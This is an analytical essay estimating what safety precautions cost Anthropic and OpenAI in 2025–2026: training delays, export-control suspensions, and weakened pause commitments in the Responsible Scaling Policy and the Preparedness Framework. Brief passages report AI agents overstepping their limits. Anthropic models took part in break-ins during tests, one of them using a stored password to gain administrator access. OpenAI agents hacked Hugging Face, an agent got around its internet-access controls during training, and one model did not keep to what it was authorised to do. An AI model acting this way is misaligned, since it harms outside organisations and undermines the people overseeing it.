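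Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

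Penalties like these depend on judges and on who holds office, so they are poor evidence about what AI customers want. They still matter to a developer deciding whether it can afford a restriction. Governments can also help careful developers by requiring every developer to adopt a precaution that only the careful ones would otherwise pay for.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The export controls of June 2026 came from a separate dispute. AllMind dates the order to 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on sale. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to ensure it complied. It also publicly disputed the government's reasons. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, though Mythos 5 returned only for a group of US organisations.

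Anthropic's revenue averaged $127 million a day in that quarter, so it would normally have earned about $2.3 billion in 18 days. Customers could still buy its older models, which Fable had hardly had time to replace. Each tenth of normal sales lost during the suspension would have cost Anthropic about $229 million, or 2 per cent of the quarter's revenue, but the share it actually lost is unknown.

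Revenue for the quarter still more than doubled. The third quarter may also have been slow because customers who could not rely on Fable in June were slower to adopt it afterwards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises another possible cause, that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products may be close to saturation.

The suspension does not belong in *c*, because Anthropic did not choose it. The company had spent the spring warning that models like Mythos were dangerous, and these warnings may have encouraged officials to act. If so, being open about risks hurt the company, but the government might have ordered the suspension anyway once it learned what the models could do.

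### Delays and pauses in training

In its Form S-1, Anthropic warned investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". One such precaution was the pre-training delay to guard against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Theft could put a dangerous system in the hands of criminals or a hostile government, and it would also give away a product that was very expensive to build. A developer interested only in profit would want good security too, so safety can account for only part of the delay.

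Anthropic paused other work to fix problems after its own failures. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four Anthropic models were involved in break-ins during cybersecurity tests, in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, in which models learn by trial and error.

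Including the cost of these repairs in *c* would overstate the cost of care, because better precautions might have prevented the incidents and the pauses. A careless developer risks larger costs of the same kind. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning in Anthropic's S-1 that the company might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" if it discovered dangerous abilities after release. Any developer could face that expense, and one that tested its models less would probably face it more often.

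Delays are expensive for Anthropic because its sales depend on new models. Wang and Soni reported that the company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace its development.

### What a month's delay might cost

Models less than six months old brought in over 80 per cent of Anthropic's $16.96 billion in third-quarter revenue, so they earned at least:

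$16.96 billion × 0.8 ÷ 92 days = $147 million a day

Over 30 days, that comes to $4.4 billion. Anthropic would keep most of this money if a new model arrived a month late, because customers would go on paying for the previous one. If the delay lost Anthropic a tenth of it, the loss would be about $440 million, or 2.6 per cent of the quarter's revenue. The tenth is an assumption, and the loss is proportional to it.

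| Share of new-model sales lost | Cost of a 30-day delay | Share of the quarter's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $220 million | 1.3% |
| 10% | $440 million | 2.6% |
| 25% | $1.1 billion | 6.5% |
| 50% | $2.2 billion | 13% |

Another way to estimate the cost is to assume that all of Anthropic's growth comes from new models and that a delay sets that growth back by 30 days. At the third quarter's growth rate of 47 per cent, revenue for the quarter would be about 12 per cent, or $2.0 billion, lower. This estimate is close to the bottom row of the table and is probably too high, because customers also find new uses for models they already have.

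The right share depends heavily on what rivals do during the delay. Most customers will probably wait if no other developer releases anything better that month. But if OpenAI launches a better coding model, some will leave, and Anthropic may have to cut its prices to win them back.

The example also assumes that a month lost in pre-training delays the release by a month, but engineers may make up some of the time during later stages of training. Any lost sales would come when the model was due for release, possibly months after the pause, so the slow third quarter is not evidence of what the delay cost.

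Idle computers could also add to the cost of the delay. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computing in the third quarter. If the delayed run had needed a tenth of that capacity, leaving it unused for 30 days would have wasted about $326 million. But Anthropic needed more capacity for its customers at the time, and it could have used some of the chips to serve them or for other research.

### OpenAI's pauses

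OpenAI now relies much less than Anthropic on a reputation for caution, but it has also delayed models over safety. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to the Press Trust of India, the company stopped training its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around the controls on its internet access during training.

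OpenAI's measures, like Anthropic's pauses after its own incidents, were mainly repairs. OpenAI also had reason to fear lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers if its agents broke into another company's systems. A developer that cared only about profit might have paused training too.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like voluntary caution. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but in internal tests it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release. The company acted before the public had used the model, although the summer's incidents had made ignoring such a test result a much greater commercial risk.

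If new models bring in the same share of revenue at OpenAI as at Anthropic, and a delay also loses a tenth of those sales, each month without GPT-6.1 would cost OpenAI about $260 million on quarterly revenue of $10 billion. Both assumptions come from the Anthropic example, so this is only a guess at the scale. OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6 Astra in September, and many customers may have been satisfied with it.

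OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50 per cent in the third quarter, although it paused training in August and September. Customers were buying models it had already finished, and it had cut its prices. The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 could not appear before the fourth quarter.

Delays at both Anthropic and OpenAI affect competition between them less than a delay at only one. If a month's pause costs each company 2.6 per cent of its revenue, neither loses ground to the other, although Google or a Chinese developer may gain on both. How much ground a company loses by pausing therefore depends on how many rivals pause at the same time. Anthropic's position that the whole industry should slow down together follows the same logic, and is also the position that would hurt its business least.

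### How the costs compare

A rough estimate of *c* for Anthropic in the year to September 2026 is 6 to 16 log points. This is the sum of the China ban (4 to 8 points), the lost defence contracts (1 point) and a month's delay in training (1 to 7 points). It counts the whole delay as care and includes the cost of that delay, even though the lost sales may come later. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by about 251 log points over the same year, so the company could afford these measures.

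A cost of that size would still be well above the threshold between punishment and neutrality, which is one point a year, unless care brought in enough customers, money and staff to offset it. The estimate excludes Mythos Preview, the classifiers, any precautions that Anthropic considered too expensive to take, and the penalties that the government imposed beyond cancelling its own contracts with the company.

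The amounts in the table below should not be added together, because some are yearly losses and others are single events.

| Episode | Source of the cost | Estimated size | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude held back, 2022 | Voluntary care | Possibly the lead in consumer AI | Weak: Amodei's own judgement, with no figure |
| Misuse classifiers, 2025 and 2026 | Voluntary care | 23.7% more computing at first, about 1% later | Good for computing and refusals, none for lost customers |
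| Ban on Chinese-controlled customers, 2025 | Voluntary care, partly commercial | $200–400 million a year | Fair: two similar company estimates, unaudited |
| Lost Pentagon contracts, 2026 | A customer's response to voluntary care | Over $150 million a year | Fair: court filings by an interested party |
| Supply-chain designation, 2026 | Government penalty, and customers' fear of it | About $300 million in specific deals, with billions claimed | Weak: partly forecasts, and courts blocked some of the penalty |
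| Restricted release of Mythos Preview, 2026 | Voluntary care, possibly also a capacity shortage | Unknown | Weak: no comparison with a full release |
| Suspension of Fable 5, 2026 | Government order | $229 million for each tenth of sales lost | Good for dates, none for the share lost |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay, 2026 | Voluntary care, partly commercial | About $440 million, with a range of $220 million to $2.2 billion | Good for revenue, but the share lost is assumed |
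| Anthropic's pauses after its break-ins, 2026 | Repair after its own failures | Unknown | Weak: disclosed without a cost |
| OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | Repair after its own failures | Unknown | Weak: disclosed without a cost |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, 2026 | Mostly voluntary care | About $260 million a month | Very weak: uses assumptions from the Anthropic example |

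## Whether safety commitments weakened as the firms grew

Revenue does not show which practices a developer has kept or dropped, so the developers' published safety policies are better evidence of selection among practices. Anthropic and OpenAI have each issued several versions, and readers can compare the wording.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models with more dangerous abilities need higher levels. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause development or delay a release whenever its safeguards fell short of what its models required. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy, which it said it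 was adopting "unilaterally".

At that time, Anthropic promised to judge the danger of its models as if no other company's language models existed, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024 by adding a footnote, which remained in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 comparison by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the footnote an "escape clause". Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would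 have to acknowledge how high that risk was and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It now requires Anthropic to delay development if the company has a clear lead over every rival and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic may end the delay once it no longer believes its lead is significant. It must also delay if all its close rivals have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched. These duties apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

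| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | Whenever its models outgrow its safeguards | When it lacks the required safeguards and interim measures are not enough | When it has a clear lead, or when all its close rivals are safer |
| Effect of a careless rival | None, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic has no duty to delay |
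| Security against theft by states | Not yet defined | Expected for the most dangerous models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Preparing for a pause | Finances must be able to support one | Staff should know that one is possible | No requirement |

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its default. It used to plan strict safeguards for future models, which it could relax if rivals were careless. The default safeguards are now weaker, and Anthropic has to strengthen them only if rivals are careful or far behind.

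Later revisions did not restore the promise. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), Anthropic said it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. This states an intention but does not oblige the company to pause, which it was always free to do.

The July version also changed the definition of a highly capable model. A model now qualifies if AI systems could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, the effective computing power behind AI models grows 9-fold in a normal year, so it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the pace. If AI tools greatly accelerated research but other obstacles kept the overall pace constant, a model would not meet the second test, and Anthropic might have no duty to delay.

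### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 was that one developer cannot control the total risk from AI. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic thus wrote the selection argument into its own policy, although the company's existence depends on rejecting that argument's conclusion. It added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it changed its promise in response to competition before it had to decide whether to pause.

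Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals, including that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

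Some of the safeguards in the old policy might also have been impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that its highest security standard, SL5, was "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also turned the next-highest standard, SL4, into a recommendation for the industry, which RAND's statement about SL5 does not explain.

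Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead, but not if it has a close rival. Ambiguous thresholds and difficult security requirements would trouble a developer in either position, so competition is the best explanation for this particular change.

The loss of the promise matters less if Anthropic would never have kept it. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, and they argue that it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment it would not follow. They also say the old policy created a perverse incentive, since a developer that must pause after crossing a threshold has a reason to deny crossing it.

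Critics respond that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. The 2023 wording supports them, since it made the pause unconditional with a narrow exception for emergencies. The company's defenders can cite the footnote from October 2024, but that would only mean the promise was weakened 16 months earlier. Williams and Freund add that breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas admitting to high risk in a published report would probably get less attention.

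The timing of another change is also suspicious. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. However, Anthropic was already writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, so the change saved it little work in the short term.

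Several smaller changes probably had other causes.

| Change | Anthropic's reason | Likely role of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests at least every six months instead of three (2024) | Frequent tests left too little time to improve them | Small: the company had missed a deadline by only three days |
| No duty to define the next safety level in advance (March 2025) | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups | Unclear |
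| No required protection against sophisticated insiders (May 2025) | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by customers was more likely | Possible: the stricter ASL-3 safeguards took effect that month |
| Unredacted risk reports for at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance (July 2026) | Some of the information was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company | Small |

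Growth also made the original promise more expensive to keep. Anthropic's revenue averaged $3.4 million a month in 2023 and was running at almost $1.2 billion a month in February 2026. A pause that cut one month's sales by a tenth would have cost the company about $340,000 in 2023 and $117 million in February 2026.

But Anthropic can now afford a pause more easily than it could in 2023. Its reserves would cover about two years of its computing commitments, and it could keep selling existing models while it paused work on new ones. However, the company says it fears being overtaken, and its reserves would not remove that risk.

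### Restrictions dropped to raise capital

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and having no shareholders protected it from investors more completely than any safety policy could. In 2019, it created a company that could take investors' money, but it left the nonprofit in control. It also capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit.

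OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation. In May, Altman had told staff that the cap made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong ones. OpenAI also faced pressure from investors, including SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, which had said it might invest billions of dollars less if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year.

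Competition for capital led OpenAI to remove a limit on profit. OpenAI had also planned to take control away from its nonprofit, but it gave up that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now a foundation that owns about 26 per cent of OpenAI, still appoints the company's directors. When deciding questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, a legal protection that the attorneys general helped to preserve.

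Anthropic's decision to seek money from Gulf states, also in 2025, is an even clearer case of competitive pressure, because Amodei did not claim that the objection to enriching dictators had been mistaken. But refusing the money had been a political and ethical restriction, and accepting it did not directly make any model less safe.

### How OpenAI treats careless rivals

OpenAI's counterpart to the Responsible Scaling Policy is its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still posed a "high" risk after safeguards and from continuing to develop one that posed a "critical" risk. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

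OpenAI attached conditions to this. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2024 footnote set no such minimum, so OpenAI's provision was stricter in this respect.

Even so, a minimum based on a rival can be very low. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's score 3. If OpenAI met the other conditions, it could lower its own to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. The least careful developer with a dangerous model would then influence how careful everyone else had to be.

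OpenAI added its provision six months after Anthropic's footnote. It may have copied Anthropic or reached the same conclusion because it faced the same competitors. In either case, a developer that loosens its rules makes it easier for others to do so. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding the new disclosures that Anthropic offered in exchange.

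### What the firms kept and added

Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards in February 2026. It promised to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons, including the misuse classifiers, whatever its rivals did. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the total danger from its models and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. These reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

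If Anthropic decides to continue largely because other developers' models already pose similar dangers, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy cannot approve the report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly agree.

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company to check its safety. Anthropic also supports regulation and endorsed California's SB 53, which requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks. Williams and Freund think the company should do more to support regulation, because a problem that no single developer can solve is a reason for strong laws.

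These additions make it harder for Anthropic to hide a danger, but they hurt its business far less than a pause would. A report takes staff time and may embarrass the company, and a law that binds every developer does not put Anthropic behind its rivals. The selection argument predicts this pattern, in which a firm keeps the precautions its business can withstand and replaces the most damaging ones with less damaging alternatives.

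The restriction on Mythos Preview does not fit this pattern. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic listed cyberattacks among the abilities that might need stronger safeguards, but it dropped them from version 3.0 without explanation. Two months later, it withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because of the model's skill at finding software flaws, although the policy no longer required this. A company's written commitments can weaken while its conduct remains careful, so comparing only the policies would overstate the decline.

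In 2023, Anthropic said that anyone using an ASL-3 model should keep prompts and responses for at least 30 days, and that customers could store the data themselves where appropriate. Commercial pressure evidently changed the data retention rule for Fable and Mythos in 2026, but the replacement gave customers control of the data, which was close to what Anthropic had originally proposed.

### Why rivals copied Anthropic

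Anthropic counts rivals' safety frameworks as a success for the race to the top. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. OpenAI's came three months later and Google DeepMind's eight months later. By early 2026, 11 other companies had safety frameworks, according to Williams and Freund.

In version 1.0, Anthropic credited Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, with developing the general approach, and acknowledged government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Rivals could have learned of the approach from the same sources. The British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

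Government action explains most of the later frameworks better than competition with Anthropic does. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published its own that month, and the deadline explains its 17-month delay better than competition does. California, New York and the European Union have since required frameworks by law or through official codes.

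Anthropic can still claim some credit, because its voluntary policy gave governments a working example. If legislators copied that policy and made it mandatory for all developers, Anthropic raised the industry's standards through politics. But this would not show that customers or recruits had avoided developers without frameworks, as the race-to-the-top argument requires.

Misuse classifiers are better evidence of imitation because they cost money to run. Anthropic says some other companies have introduced classifiers similar to its own for biological weapons. OpenAI activated stronger biological safeguards in July 2025, two months after Anthropic did. But OpenAI had planned for that risk in 2023 and its models were approaching the same level of ability, so it might have added the safeguards at about the same time even if Anthropic had not existed.

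The quickest imitation came in September 2026, when Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. No law required the pledge, but OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and the company needed to reassure officials and customers. The race to the top would explain the pledge much better if Altman had made it before that incident, after losing customers to Anthropic. No known case of imitation clearly followed from lost business.

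### What the Trust and the founders can enforce

Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes, which protects its managers from impatient shareholders. Anthropic says in its Form S-1 that this majority also applies to electing the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports that this control ends about three years after fewer than three of the seven founders remain at the company.

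The same arrangement protects the founders if they become less careful, because public shareholders who wanted more safety would have no more influence than those who wanted less. Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation are also a weak constraint, since directors have wide discretion and people outside the company cannot sue to enforce those duties.

That leaves the Long-Term Benefit Trust as the main check on the founders. It can elect and remove a majority of the board, and the board can replace the chief executive. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to veto Anthropic's choice of reviewers. But it cannot order a pause or block a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves such changes after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause despite this procedure.

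The Trust's most powerful right may also be hard to use. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. He also thinks it looks more like an ordinary governance body than one focused on AI safety. According to the Los Angeles Times column, nobody knows what would happen if the Trust decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety and tried to use its board majority to correct them.

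OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but it reinstated him within days, after almost all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of those employees stood to lose a chance to sell valuable shares. Anthropic's employees now own far more valuable shares, and if most of them opposed the company's trustees, Anthropic could lose the people it needs to build and protect its models.

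Even a perfectly loyal board would control only Anthropic's own decisions. Customers could still leave for a rival with a better model, and suppliers would still expect payment for computing power. Founder control lets Anthropic accept those losses longer than most listed companies could, but it does not reduce them.

### The prospectus and the listing-day pledge

Mowshowitz thought the S-1 played down both Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety and the danger of AI. In his view, the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. He noted that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering.

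In Anthropic's defence, fear of lawsuits could explain much of this, and the company did not hide its mission. The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in the document, and Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose existential risks. The founders also did not need investors' support for future sacrifices, because they have enough votes to make them without it.

This explains the cautious tone better than it explains the lack of detail. If the founders had a definite plan to give up billions of dollars for safety, it would matter to investors, so the company would have had to disclose it. Mowshowitz is therefore probably right that Anthropic had made no firm decision to bear such costs alone, though it could still decide to do so in an emergency.

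Amodei sounded much firmer on 19 November, when trading began. Hindustan Times quotes him as promising that Anthropic would take as long as it needed in training and deploying its systems to be confident that they were safe and would remain under human control. He added that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

Taken literally, Amodei's statement restores much of the 2023 promise. He made no exception for cases where a careless rival is about to take the lead, but the Responsible Scaling Policy does not require Anthropic to delay in such cases. Mowshowitz also reads the S-1 as making it the whole industry's task to slow the frontier. These statements are compatible only if Anthropic expects to become confident in its systems without falling behind, or if it would accept a delay that its policy does not require.

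Anthropic has resisted political pressure better than business pressure. It kept its restrictions on military use despite the Pentagon's threats, and it has made some commercial sacrifices, such as banning Chinese-controlled customers. But it accepted Gulf money to keep up with its rivals and changed its retention rule after customers complained. It also dropped its promise to pause, because other developers might not.

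The pledge also leaves Anthropic to judge its own confidence, and a company under pressure may become confident sooner. Amodei could make the pledge easier to check by adding it to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which would then require Anthropic to delay even when a rival is ahead and let an outside reviewer decide when the delay may end. Anthropic could still amend the policy later, but only with the board's approval, and it would have to publish the change.
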